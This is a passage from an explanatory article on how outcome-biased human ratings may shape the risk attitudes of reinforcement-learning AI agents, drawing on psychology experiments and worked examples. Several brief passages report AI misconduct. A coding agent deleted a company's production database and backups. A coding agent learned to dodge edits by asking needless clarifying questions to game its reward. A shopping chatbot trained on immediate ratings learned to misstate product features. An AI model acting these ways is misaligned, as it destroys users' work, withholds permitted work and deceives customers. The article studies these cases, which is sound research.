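# How outcome-biased human feedback shapes the risk attitudes AI agents learn

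## What are outcome-biased ratings, and how could they affect an agent's attitude to risk?

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, beyond what the result reveals about the decision's quality. People show it when they call a doctor reckless because a patient died, even though the treatment was sensible given the evidence at the time. The bias matters for AI agents, which are programs that pursue a task through a series of actions, because developers train them partly on ratings of their finished work. Chance affects many of the results, so a rater who looks mainly at the result will overrate a careless agent that was lucky and underrate a careful one that was unlucky. Training on such ratings could make an agent too willing to take risks or too cautious. It could also do no harm, if good and bad luck cancel out over many runs.

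### Agents, luck and attitudes to risk

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial, error and reward. An agent observes the state of its environment, acts, and observes the new state. Its policy is the rule, learned in training, by which it chooses actions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) defines a policy as a function that gives each possible action a probability in each state, so an agent may act differently when it encounters the same state again. A run, called a "trajectory" in the technical literature, is one complete episode of the agent's behaviour with its result. A coding agent's run includes every file it opened, every command it issued and the software as the agent left it.

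In a stochastic environment the same action can lead to different results by chance. Lambert writes the probability of a whole run as a product. In words:

probability of a run = P(starting state) × P(action, given the state) × P(next state, given the state and the action), with the last two factors repeated for every step

The policy determines the probability of each action, and training can change only that. The environment determines the probability of the next state, such as the chance that the network drops halfway through a write or that an old library happens to be compatible with a new one. A finished run is a single draw from the product of these action and state probabilities, and a person looking at it often cannot tell from the result alone how much each factor contributed.

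The return is the total reward collected in a run. The expected return is a policy's average return over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability, and reinforcement learning normally aims to maximize it. The two can differ in every run. For example, a bet that pays 10 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails has an expected return of 5, but each run returns either 10 or 0.

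A risk-neutral agent chooses by expected return alone. A risk-seeking agent accepts a lower expected return to get more variance, meaning results that spread more widely around their average, and a risk-averse agent accepts a lower expected return to get less variance. These terms describe patterns of choice, not feelings. Taking a large gamble doesn't by itself make an agent risk-seeking, because a risk-neutral agent will also take one whenever its expected return is higher than that of the safe alternative.

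### How ratings train an agent

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without showing them the true reward. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour and picked the clip they preferred. The researchers fitted a reward model, which predicts human judgements, to these comparisons. They then used a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to train the agent's policy to maximise predicted reward. Using a reward model saves human labour, since such agents may need thousands of hours of experience and people had to judge less than 1% of it.

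Developers of language models adopted this method. In Lambert's account, they first teach a model to follow instructions, then train a reward model on human preferences, and finally optimise the language model against the reward model. One difference, he notes, is that the environment in ordinary chat training has no next state. The model receives a prompt, writes one answer, and the episode ends. Luck can therefore have little effect on what follows from the model's choice, but it can have a large effect when an agent edits a live system.

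Developers can also use ratings more directly in training, as rewards for the runs that people rated. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company Cursor turns users' responses to its deployed coding agent, Composer, into reward signals and ships an updated model as often as every five hours. They expect agents to work for longer between contacts with the user, who will then judge "a complete outcome" rather than a single edit. They consider such feedback rarer but clearer. Longer runs also leave more time for luck to affect the outcome before anyone judges it.

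Feedback from real users is also lopsided. In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) labelled user reactions in 125,528 runs of coding agents. Excluding the opening task descriptions, 76.6% of the reactions were neutral, 20.0% negative and only 3.5% positive. Users mostly move on to the next request when the work is right and speak up when it is wrong. An agent that took a needless risk without causing a problem would therefore often get no comment, just like one that took a sensible precaution. The team also labelled whether each verdict was fair, since a user may reject work that followed the instructions correctly. Such labels could in principle mark bad luck too, though they were not designed for that.

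Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* that signals of success from working agents tend to be noisy, delayed and sparse. They trained a critic, which can serve as a reward model, to predict 24 features of the agent's behaviour along with whatever human feedback existed. Other developers use an AI judge, because people cannot grade so many long and complex runs. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) reports that a judge reversed roughly one in ten of its correct verdicts when someone who admitted to having only skimmed the run casually remarked that the agent might not have finished its task, even though the judge could inspect the evidence for itself. This is confirmation bias, not outcome bias, but it shows that a judge with access to the facts can still fail to weigh them properly.

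### Outcome bias, hindsight bias and fair inference

The standard definition of outcome bias comes from psychology. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked people to judge decisions such as this one. A 55-year-old man has a heart condition that causes chest pain and has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician goes ahead with the operation. In one version it succeeds, and in the other the man dies. The physician knew the same things in both versions, including the 8% risk, so the decision quality is also the same. Decision quality means how good the choice was given what could be known when the physician made it. People nonetheless rated the decision higher after a success. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) reproduced this result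 with a much larger sample in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*.

The careful set-up matters because it is often reasonable to use results as evidence. Baron and Hershey separate what only the decision maker knew from what only the judge knows and from what both know. If the decision maker had private information, a bad result is a clue to it. For example, someone who knows only that an accident happened may fairly suspect a bad decision. Results can also correct beliefs about the odds in a series of similar decisions. Drawing cards from an unfamiliar deck gives information about its share of red cards, whereas drawing them with replacement from a deck known to be ordinary does not. A judgment shows outcome bias when the result changes it despite revealing nothing about the decision maker's private information or the odds.

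Raters of AI agents will often have a good reason to consider results. They may not know what the agent checked before it acted, and a ruined database is then decent evidence that it checked too little. A rating that depends on the result is therefore not automatically biased, and psychologists have argued over how much of the research on the subject had shown a bias. Hershey and Baron criticised other studies on this ground in 1992, and Lipshitz replied in *Judgment by Outcomes* (1995) that judgement by results can be studied separately from the question of bias. His point has some force for training, because the learning algorithm receives the same number whether or not the rater had a good reason for it. The reason still affects how useful the number is, since a justified inference adds information about the agent's choice, while a biased one adds only the luck of that run.

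Hindsight bias is the separate error of believing, after an event, that its result was more predictable than it was. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch (2015), in *Looking back on the London Olympics*, illustrate the difference with a risky operation that ends in the patient's death. Hindsight bias leads an observer to exaggerate how foreseeable the death was, while outcome bias leads an observer to think worse of the decision to operate, or of the surgeon, because the patient died.

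Hindsight bias can contribute to outcome bias. In ten experiments with 2,043 participants, Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, found that a harmful result made people think harm had been more probable, which in turn led them to assign more blame. By contrast, Blank and colleagues surveyed people about the decision to give London the 2012 Olympics and found that how successful people thought the Games were and how foreseeable they found the outcome were independently associated with their verdicts on the decision. That study was correlational and covered a single event, so it doesn't settle how the two biases combine in general. Telling people who rate agents the true odds should reduce hindsight bias but may not remove outcome bias, since Baron and Hershey's subjects knew the odds and were still influenced by the result.

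### Two examples: BACKUP and BOLD FIX

Two small decision problems make the question precise. Both use invented numbers, in arbitrary units of value to the user, and assume known odds.

In BACKUP, an agent is about to change a database. It can make a backup first, which always uses time and storage worth 1 unit, or skip the backup and take a 5% chance of losing 100 units. Skipping has an expected loss of 0.05 × 100 = 5 units, five times what the backup uses. Yet nothing goes wrong in 95 out of 100 runs, and in those runs skipping the backup looks slightly better because the agent finishes the same work sooner.

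In BOLD FIX, an agent has to repair a faulty program. It can apply a patch that is worth 6 for certain, or attempt a bold repair that is worth 10 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing. The bold repair has the higher expected return (0.8 × 10 = 8, against 6), but when it fails, a rater sees an agent that gave up a certain 6 and delivered nothing.

| Example | Choice | Possible returns | Expected return | Standard deviation |
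|---|---|---|---|---|
| BACKUP | Make the backup | −1 always | −1 | 0 |
| BACKUP | Skip it | 0 (95%) or −100 (5%) | −5 | 21.8 |
| BOLD FIX | Apply the patch | 6 always | 6 | 0 |
| BOLD FIX | Attempt the bold repair | 10 (80%) or 0 (20%) | 8 | 4 |

The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures the spread of the results. A risk-neutral agent makes the backup and attempts the bold repair. Skipping the backup is risk-seeking, as defined above, because the agent accepts a worse average and a wider spread. Settling for the patch is risk-averse. Including both cases guards against treating caution as always right, because an agent that has learned only to avoid gambles gets BACKUP right and BOLD FIX wrong.

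Losses like the one in BACKUP do happen. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent said afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only a staging environment, used for testing. The backups were on the same storage volume as the live data, according to Jacobs's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, and the surviving copy was three months old. The backup in the example therefore has to be one that survives the accident. Nothing in the PocketOS case points to outcome-biased training as the cause, but it illustrates what the loss of 100 stands for and how ordinary the task may look before the loss.

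### Which choice does training reinforce?

Suppose that developers train an agent on ratings of finished runs of BACKUP and BOLD FIX. Outcome bias alone doesn't determine whether the agent will learn to gamble or to be timid. Skipping the backup usually looks better, which could encourage gambling, but failed repairs draw complaints, which could encourage timidity.

A rating may depend partly on the quality of the decision and partly on the realised result. The outcome weight, λ, is the share that depends on the result, from 0 to 1. The rating function, f, converts the value of a result into a score. Even if the rater looks only at the result (λ = 1), scores proportional to true value would favour the better choice in both examples when averaged over enough runs. In BACKUP, making the backup would average −1 and skipping it −5, and in BOLD FIX, the bold fix would average 8 and the patch 6.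 This is a correctly averaged outcome reward. But if f compresses disasters, so that losing the database lowers the score only slightly more than a minor annoyance does, skipping the backup can score higher on average. Similarly, the patch can score higher than the bold fix if f gives any failure a low enough score.

The effect on an agent's attitude to risk also depends on how ratings are used to update its policy. Averaging scores over many runs, asking which of two runs was better, and imitating only the successful runs can lead to different attitudes from the same results. In BACKUP, comparing single runs captures the fact that skipping won 95 times in 100, but not that the five losses were enormous.

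A deployed agent has already become over-cautious, though this came from how its reward was calculated, not from outcome bias in users' ratings. Part of the reward for Cursor's agent, Composer, depended on the edits it made. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it was not penalised for code it had not written. The rate of editing would have dropped steeply, but the team noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function.

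## How much do results sway people who judge a decision?

In the heart-operation case, Baron and Hershey's subjects gave the physician's decision an average rating of 0.85 when the patient survived and −0.05 when he died, on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The result alone changed the average rating from mildly favourable to neutral. Twenty students judged this and 14 other medical cases, including seven pairs that differed only in whether the treatment worked. Success raised the rating by an average of 0.70 points.

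That figure probably understates the effect, because each student saw both versions of a case and many remembered their first answer and repeated it. The two ratings were identical in 46% of pairs. When they differed, the successful version got the higher rating almost five times as often as the failed one.

Aiyer and colleagues avoided this problem by showing each of their 692 online participants only one version of the heart case. Participants had to correctly answer questions about the case, including one about the 8% death rate, before they could rate the decision.

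| Who decided | Mean rating after success | Mean rating after failure | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

Cohen's d is the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread of individual ratings, and psychologists conventionally call 0.8 large. Failure lowered the physician's ratings more than the patient's, although participants rated the two about equally after a success. An AI agent, like the physician, decides on someone else's behalf, but nobody in this experiment judged a machine. Ratings also varied more after a failure (a standard deviation of 1.47, against 0.81 after a success), so an unlucky decision maker's score depended more on who was judging.

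People disagree about whether results should count at all. Baron and Hershey asked eight of their students after the experiment. Seven said that results should not count and one was unsure, yet the seven had still rated successes higher. Most of Aiyer and colleagues' participants thought that results should count, and the average answer was above 4 on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). They answered after rating the decision, so some may have been defending the rating they had just given. Only 44 people said that results should not count, and even they rated the decision higher after success (1.71 on average) than after failure (0.96). If a developer told raters to ignore results, most would therefore have to change their standard, and the rest might not follow the one they already hold.

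### Gambles with known odds

Subjects might suspect that a physician knew more than the description mentions. Baron and Hershey's third experiment gave them less reason for such doubts, because a fair roulette wheel determined every result and subjects knew that the decision maker had no further information. In one set of cases, a man chose between $200 for certain and an 80% chance of $300. He learned how the gamble came out whether or not he took it. Forty subjects rated his decision on a scale from −30 to 30.

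| His choice | How the gamble came out | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble | Won $300 | 7.5 |
| Gamble | Won nothing | −6.5 |
| Sure $200 | Would have won $300 | 9.3 |
| Sure $200 | Would have won nothing | 15.1 |

Subjects rated the gambler 14 points lower when he lost than when he won. Even when a man had taken the sure $200, they thought better of him if the wheel showed that the gamble he had turned down would have lost.

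Subjects also rated the sure $200 above the gamble however the wheel landed, although the gamble was worth $240 on average. Someone could hold this preference before the wheel spins, so it isn't outcome bias. It disappeared when neither option was certain (a 25% chance of $200 against a 20% chance of $300). Baron and Hershey recognised this pattern as the certainty effect, the extra appeal of a guaranteed gain. Raters with the same preference would favour the patch in BOLD FIX even if they ignored results. Caution in a trained agent could therefore come from the raters' own attitude to risk as well as from outcome bias.

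In another experiment, students judged a decision maker by results even when other evidence pointed the other way. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine that a classmate was drawing cards for both of them, and that each would win $20 if the card was red. The classmate could draw from an ordinary deck, half red and half black, or from one with an unknown mix. In one condition the classmate drew first from the unknown deck and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck is short of red, but not after a red one. The classmate who lost both times had therefore decided better than the one who won both times. Yet after two wins, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate decide for them and 1 became less willing. After two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

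### Judgements with money at stake

Those ratings cost the judges nothing, and people might judge more carefully when their own money is at stake. Economists tested this with 134 students in the Dutch city of Tilburg, paired as adviser and client. The adviser divided 100 of the client's points between a safe asset, which kept its value, and a risky one, which had a one-in-three chance of a 250% profit and otherwise lost everything. The risky asset earned 16.7% on average. The client saw how the adviser had divided the points and could then pay the adviser up to 100 points from a separate fund.

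Clients who had to set the payment before learning how the investment turned out paid an average of 18.7 points when it later succeeded and 18.9 when it failed. Clients who saw the result first paid 28.8 points after a success and 10.5 after a failure. Luck nearly tripled the adviser's reward, even though each client was paired with the same adviser for five rounds and so had good reason to reward the strategy they wanted repeated.

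When an investment succeeded, clients paid about 0.46 points more for each additional point the adviser had put at risk, but when it failed, the amount lost made no significant difference. Payments could not fall below zero, which limited how far a large loss could reduce them, but the pattern held when the researchers excluded payments of zero. If people who rate AI agents behave similarly, losing 100 units in BACKUP might lower the agent's score hardly more than losing 10.

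Explicit instructions did not protect advisers from bad luck either. In a further experiment in Heidelberg, clients first named the investment strategy they wanted, from very conservative to aggressive growth, and later sent the adviser a message about how satisfied they were with the decision. Advisers who ignored the request and were lucky got an average satisfaction score of 1.1, compared with 0.6 for those who followed it and were unlucky.

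In these experiments the client gained or lost money along with the investment, so a good mood or a sense of fairness might explain some of the generosity. *Why Blame?* (Gurdal, Miller and Rustichini, 2013) included cases in which the random result affected nobody's income. In each round, one participant chose between a sure sum and a lottery on behalf of another. The experimenters then rolled a four-sided die in front of everyone to settle the lottery, even if the first participant had chosen the sure sum. The second participant received the proceeds of the choice and divided up to $15 of the experimenters' money between the chooser and a random third party, but could not keep any of it.

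When the chooser had taken the sure sum, the die did not affect anyone's earnings, but recipients still paid choosers $1.67 less if the lottery would have won. When the chooser had taken the lottery, recipients paid them $4.42 more after a win than after a loss, after adjusting for the recipient's own winnings and for how good the choice had looked in advance. Recipients gave the third party more when they gave the chooser less, so they were not simply less generous to everyone after a disappointment.

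Recipients also rewarded better decisions, paying choosers about 49 cents more for each dollar by which the chosen option beat the alternative in expected value. The largest such difference in the experiment was $4.50, which added about $2.20 to the payment, half of what a lucky roll added for someone who had chosen the lottery. In other sessions, recipients had to pay a dollar of their own for every dollar they gave. They gave less overall and luck had a smaller effect, but it still changed payments by $0.79 when the chooser had turned down the lottery and $2.51 when the chooser had taken it.

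### Results as evidence about hidden decisions

The usual defence of judging by results is that they are evidence about decisions the judge cannot see. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2021), in *By chance or by choice?*, studied how well people use that evidence. A leader secretly chose between two investments for a group of three. The generous choice cost the leader more and succeeded 75% of the time, while the other cost less and succeeded 25% of the time. The other members then estimated how likely the leader was to have made the generous choice, given a good or a bad result.

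According to probability theory, a member who at first thinks both choices equally likely should put the chance of a generous choice at 75% after a success and 25% after a failure. On average, members adjusted their estimates too little after successes, which they attributed to luck, and by about the right amount after failures, so leaders got too little credit. These results allow for a separate error, which was that members gave their initial beliefs too little weight. The shortfall in credit came from members who chose the cheap option themselves when it was their turn to lead, or said they would have. The finding may therefore apply less to AI agents, which don't usually have to spend their own money to be careful.

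The defence does not work for the roulette wheel, the Tilburg investments or the public die. Those judges knew the choice, the odds and the source of the luck, so they could learn nothing more about the decision from the result. The defence is stronger for the medical cases, because participants may have doubted that they knew everything the physician knew. Baron and Hershey accept this possibility, but argue that the judgement would still be biased if the judge had no good reason for that doubt.

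Gurdal and colleagues suggest that judges who see everything still react to results because they carry over a habit from situations in which effort is hidden. An employer who can't see how hard someone works may have to pay by results, since otherwise the worker has no reason to make an effort. The employer then has to pay by results even after bad luck, and even when confident that the worker tried.

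By the same argument, developers have a reason to keep some weight on results, because rewarding good ones can reinforce thoroughness that raters cannot see. Ignoring results entirely would remove the noise from luck but also lose this benefit.

### Lucky footballers and unlucky coaches

Professionals with a lot at stake also let results sway their judgment. Gauriot and Page (2019), in *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, studied football shots that hit the frame of the goal, where a tiny difference in the ball's path decides whether it goes in. Their article in The Conversation reports more than 13,000 such shots, of which 2,387 went in and 10,679 bounced away. Players who scored had not performed significantly better on average than those who missed, University of Technology Sydney (2019) reports, but their coaches gave them significantly more playing time in the next match. Journalists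 and fans also rated them higher. The lucky goal helped most when it was critical to the result of the match and when the player was not yet established. Luck in the first few runs might similarly affect how people judge an AI agent without a track record.

Jedelhauser, Flepp and colleagues (2024), in *Outcome Bias Under Pressure*, studied 149 dismissals of head coaches in Europe's five top football leagues. They measured luck by injuries to opposing teams' key players, which make matches easier to win but are outside the coach's control. A coach had bad luck if his opponents had fewer key players injured than was typical for the league at that point in the season. A one-standard-deviation increase in bad luck raised the chance of dismissal by about 0.36 percentage points per match, roughly 36% of the average rate. Boards reacted more strongly to bad luck when the team was already below its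 previous season's league position.

That estimate holds the team's win percentage constant. Bad luck should influence the board mainly by reducing the number of matches the team wins, so adjusting for wins should have shrunk the effect. It is puzzling, then, that the effect was smaller without any adjustments, at about 23%. The football shots are more convincing evidence that professionals reward luck, because that comparison is closer to a random experiment.

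### Do judges punish failure more than they reward success?

The direction of the bias matters for training. If raters mostly add praise after lucky wins, gambling becomes more attractive to the agent, and if they mostly add blame after unlucky losses, it becomes less so. Most of the experiments above can't distinguish the two. Suppose that a rating combines decision quality and result in proportion to the outcome weight:

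rating = (1 − λ) × decision quality + λ × f(result)

When one rater sees a choice turn out well and another sees the same choice turn out badly, subtracting one rating from the other cancels the quality of the decision and leaves λ × [f(good result) − f(bad result)]. Researchers can't determine λ or f separately from this difference, or tell whether the good result raised the rating or the bad one lowered it. To tell which rating moved, they need ratings from people who have not seen a result, which neither Baron and Hershey nor Aiyer and colleagues collected.

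The financial experiments included people who judged decisions without knowing the result, and they suggest that success raises ratings more than failure lowers them. In Tilburg, success raised clients' payments by 9.9 points compared with what they paid without knowing the result, and failure lowered them by 8.3, but the difference between the two effects was not significant. The evidence is stronger in an online survey of 297 people by the same researchers. Participants imagined that an adviser had put either $1,500 or $8,500 of their $10,000 into the risky asset, and rated the decision separately from its result on a seven-point scale. When they were not told the result, the smaller investment averaged 4.39 and the larger 2.39. Success raised the ratings of both decisions strongly, while failure lowered them only modestly, and not significantly for the smaller investment.

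This positivity bias may partly come from the gamble the researchers used. The 2.39 for the larger investment was already close to the bottom of the scale and had little room to fall, although the 4.39 for the smaller one had plenty. The win was also more surprising, since a 250% profit is 233 percentage points above the average return and a total loss is only 117 below it. If people react to how far a result is from what they expected, they would praise more than they blame in this gamble and blame more than they praise in BACKUP, where the disaster is the rare and extreme result. None of these experiments tested that prediction.

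Other evidence suggests that people blame bad results more than they credit good ones. Jedelhauser and colleagues found that bad luck raised coaches' risk of dismissal but good luck did not significantly protect them, and Erkal and colleagues' group members gave too little credit for success. The two cases differ in kind, however, because the group members were inferring a hidden choice, while dismissal is a punishment with no equally large opposite reward. Jedelhauser and colleagues make this point about dismissal themselves and suggest that praise and punishment may work through different channels.

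Executive pay can rise or fall, which should make it a fairer test of whether judges treat good and bad luck alike, but researchers have disagreed about it for years. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001), in *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?*, found that chief executives' pay responds as much to a dollar of profit from luck as to any other dollar. Garvey and Milbourn (2003), in *Asymmetric Benchmarking in Compensation*, then reported that companies pay executives for good luck without punishing them for bad. Daniel, Li and Naveen (2020), in *Symmetry in Pay for Luck*, tried more than 200 versions of the analysis and found no asymmetry, which makes a general bias towards praise hard to defend in this setting. Executive pay is also an imperfect guide to what judges think because executives may influence their own pay, which is how Bertrand and Mullainathan interpret their result.

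So developers can't assume a single asymmetry between praise and blame. It seems to depend on the odds and stakes, what the judge can see, and how the judge can respond. In the Qwen Team's data, users commented mainly when something went wrong, a habit that could create another asymmetry for deployed agents. A developer who treats these users' silence as neutral could end up training mostly on blame, even if the same users would have praised and blamed equally when asked about every run.

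## What does an agent learn when each run is scored by its result?

In the simplest kind of training, each finished run gets one score, which the algorithm uses as the reward for adjusting the policy in small steps. It makes the actions in a run more likely if the run scored above some baseline, such as the average score of other runs on the same task, and less likely if it scored below. A bad choice that turns out well by luck therefore becomes more likely, until runs where it turns out badly reverse the change. Because each adjustment is proportional to the score's distance from the baseline, the adjustments add up in favour of whichever choice has the higher average score.

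### Outcome weight alone adds only noise

The derivations and worked numbers below are original, but they rely on standard results about expected utility and risk-sensitive reinforcement learning. In the earlier formula, a rating equals (1 − λ) × decision quality + λ × f(result). The first case is a straight line, where f(result) equals the result itself.

Let μ be the expected result of a choice and σ² the variance of its results. If the rater judges decision quality correctly, as μ, the first term is the same in every run, and the result in the second term averages μ. So

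average rating = (1 − λ)μ + λμ = μ

The outcome weight cancels out. A rater who looks only at the decision and a rater who looks only at the result give each choice the same average rating, and so does anyone in between. The best policy is therefore the same for every λ. What λ does change is the spread. Only the second term varies from run to run, so the variance of the rating is λ²σ². For an agent that skips the backup in BACKUP, the ratings are:

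| Outcome weight λ | Nothing goes wrong (95%) | Database lost (5%) | Average rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | −5 | −5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −2.5 | −52.5 | −5 | 10.9 |
| 1 | 0 | −100 | −5 | 21.8 |

Making the backup gets −1 in every row, so it wins whatever the outcome weight.

The noise is a problem, especially when few runs are rated, but developers can reduce it without changing what the agent learns. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) restates the classical argument that if a run's reward depends on that run alone, subtracting the average reward of the other runs on the task lowers the variance of the update without changing its expected value.

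In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) tested whether training still works when rewards depend partly on luck. They trained a small language model to estimate the probability that disturbing a given gene would have a strong effect on a cell. The reward for each estimate was the logarithm of the probability the model had given to the result of a real experiment. Any single reward could be misleading, since a sensible estimate of 70% earns a low reward when the effect doesn't appear. An agent scored by its results faces the same kind of luck, although this model only made predictions and didn't act. Two standard algorithms, PPO and RLOO, still produced estimates that were only about 4 percentage points from the observed frequencies on average. A third, GRPO, did much worse because it rescaled the rewards.

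### When outcome weight helps

Raters seldom know μ. Suppose that they misjudge the quality of a choice by an amount b, so that it seems to them to be worth μ + b. The average rating becomes

average rating = μ + (1 − λ)b

Here a higher outcome weight helps, because it shrinks the rater's error. A rater might believe that skipping the backup loses the database once in 200 runs, when the true rate is once in 20. The rater then puts the expected loss at 0.5 units instead of 5, and so prefers skipping the backup, which uses 1 unit. With λ = 0, the agent learns the same mistaken preference. With any λ above 1/9, the actual losses affect the ratings enough that the agent learns to make the backup. The preference for sure gains that Baron and Hershey's subjects showed would also count as a b, and a higher outcome weight would shrink it in the same way.

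More outcome weight also means more noise. If a developer averages the ratings of n runs of one choice, the expected squared error is smallest at

λ = b² / (b² + σ²/n)

For the mistaken rater above, b is 4.5, and the best weight on the result is 0.04 for a single run but 0.81 for an average of 100. Someone judging one run should give its result little weight, but someone training an agent on many runs can rely on results heavily, because averaging reduces the noise but not the rater's misjudgement.

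Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, found that ignoring results can leave users worse off. They trained shopping chatbots on feedback from a language model that played the customer. The model rated one chatbot right after the conversation and the other after learning whether the product met the customer's requirements. In a study with 200 people, users were about equally satisfied with the two at first (3.74 and 3.69 out of 5). Once they knew what they had bought, the regret rate was 64% for the first chatbot and 23% for the second. Training on immediate ratings had taught a chatbot to claim, for example, that televisions had a resolution they lacked. In the terms used here, the chatbot could increase b by misleading the customer, and training rewarded it for doing so. Baron and Hershey had noted that judging by results is especially useful when decision makers have a motive to deceive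 their evaluators about what they knew. The experiment supports showing raters the consequences, but it doesn't test how raters handle chance, because a television's resolution is hardly a matter of luck.

### Curved ratings change the attitude to risk

Training maximises the average result only if f is a straight line. If f is curved, training maximises the average of f(result), which can rank choices differently.

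Economists use the same mathematics to describe people. Stefánsson explains in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* that, in expected utility theory, the value of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Someone for whom each extra pound adds less utility than the last has a concave utility curve, which flattens as it rises, and will turn down an even chance of winning or losing £5,000. Someone with a convex curve, which steepens as it rises, will accept. Both are risk-neutral about utility but not about money. Similarly, reinforcement learning makes an agent risk-neutral about ratings, so if the ratings are a curved function of the results, the agent will not be risk-neutral about results. *Particle Value Functions* (2017) states that, in reinforcement learning, maximising the average utility of the whole return is risk-averse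 if and only if the utility function is concave, and risk-seeking if and only if it is convex.

The reason is Jensen's inequality. The average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average, and the average of a concave function is at most as large. For example, an agent might choose between an even chance of 0 or 10 and a certain 5. If the rating is the square of the result, which is convex, the gamble's average rating is 50 and the certain 5 is rated 25. If the rating is the square root, which is concave, the gamble averages 1.6 and the certain 5 is rated 2.2.

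A Taylor expansion shows how large the effect is. Near its average, a smooth f is roughly f(μ) + f′(μ)(result − μ) + ½f″(μ)(result − μ)², where f′ is the slope and f″ the curvature. Averaging over luck removes the middle term, because results lie above and below μ by amounts that cancel, and turns the last squared term into the variance:

average of f(result) ≈ f(μ) + ½f″(μ)σ²

Convex ratings therefore reward variance, while concave ratings penalize it. For the exponential curve, a common special case, *A Scheme for Dynamic Risk-Sensitive Sequential Decision Making* (2019) shows that the objective is approximately the mean return plus β/2 times the variance of the return, where β sets the attitude to risk.

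*Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) deliberately transforms the reward with an exponential curve, using a positive β to make language models try more varied solutions to mathematics problems. In its illustration, a policy chose among 100 options and started out concentrated on one worth 0.6, although another was worth 1. Ordinary training stayed at 0.6, while training with β of at least 4 found the better option. Each option had a fixed reward, so all the spread in rewards came from variety in the policy's choices. Encouraging that variety is harmless if the developer can pick the best answer afterwards, but the same objective would also favour spread that comes from luck. In BACKUP, it would favour skipping once β exceeded about 0.051. The variance approximation gives a threshold of 0.017, about a third of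 the correct value, because it describes the curve only near the average and the loss of 100 is far from it.

### Floors, ceilings and heavy blame

Raters are more likely to use a scale with a lowest possible score than one that follows a smooth exponential. Suppose the scale in BACKUP matches true value down to −10 and stops there. Losing the database then scores −10 instead of −100, so skipping the backup scores 0.05 × (−10) = −0.5 on average. Making the backup still scores −1, so the agent learns to skip it. The variance approximation misses this effect because the curve is straight around the average result of −5 and bends only at −10.

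The floor would have to be below −20 for making the backup to earn a higher average rating than skipping it. If a precaution lowers the rating by c and prevents a disaster of probability p, the disaster has to lower the rating by more than c/p for the precaution to be worthwhile. For a disaster that happens once in 1,000 runs, that is 1,000 times the penalty for the precaution. Such a large drop is difficult to fit on a scale with few steps. If raters using a seven-point scale take off one point because the backup made the agent slower, losing the database can lower the rating by at most six points, and skipping the backup lowers it by an average of only 0.3 points. If raters don't notice the delay, however, even a mild penalty for losing the database is enough for the agent to learn to make the backup. The clients in Tilburg behaved as if their scale had a floor, since their payments after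 a failure hardly depended on the amount lost.

A ceiling on scores has the opposite effect. A user who gives a 7 to any repair worth 7 or more would rate the bold repair in BOLD FIX at an average of 0.8 × 7 = 5.6, below the patch's 6. The agent would learn to choose the patch because the user gives no extra credit for a result worth more than 7.

Heavy blame for failure also makes the agent cautious in BOLD FIX. If a failed repair gets a rating of −20, although its true value is 0, the bold repair averages 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4, which is less than the patch's 6. Any rating below −10 for failure makes the patch score higher. This assumes that the rating function depends on the task, because a result worth 0 is a failure in BOLD FIX but a normal run in BACKUP.

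A rater can cause both mistakes at once by scoring every failure −15, however much damage it did. Skipping the backup would then average −0.75, which is better than the −1 for making it, so the agent would risk the rare disaster. The bold repair would average 5, which is less than the 6 for the safe option, so the agent would also refuse a sensible gamble. Stefánsson describes how the economists Friedman and Savage drew a utility curve with convex and concave stretches to explain why people gamble in casinos and also insure their houses. This agent would do roughly the reverse, turning down a gamble and going without protection.

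Blame that is harsher than praise but still proportional to the damage does less harm. Suppose raters measure BOLD FIX against the patch's value of 6 and count each unit of shortfall k times as heavily as a unit of gain. The bold repair then scores 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 6k, and it loses to the patch, which scores 0, only if k exceeds about 2.7. In BACKUP no result is better than the normal 0, so k multiplies the loss from the backup and the loss from the disaster equally, and the backup wins for any k. The evidence on people doesn't establish a single value of k, and for some judges it may be below 1, which would favour gambles with a large upside.

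When f is curved, the outcome weight λ affects the average rating as well as the noise. If the rater judges decision quality correctly, the average rating is (1 − λ)μ plus λ times the average of f(result). With the floor at −10, skipping the backup averages −5 + 4.5λ, which beats the −1 for making it only if λ is above 0.89. With failed repairs marked −20, the bold repair averages 8 − 4λ and falls below the patch if λ is above 0.5. Judging the decision well therefore gives some protection against the distortion from f. In BACKUP, a rater who gives decision quality more than a fifth of the weight will teach the agent to make the backup even if losing the database does not lower the result score at all. The protection is much weaker in BOLD FIX, and it disappears if the rater also misjudges the quality of the choice.

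### Thumbs up or thumbs down

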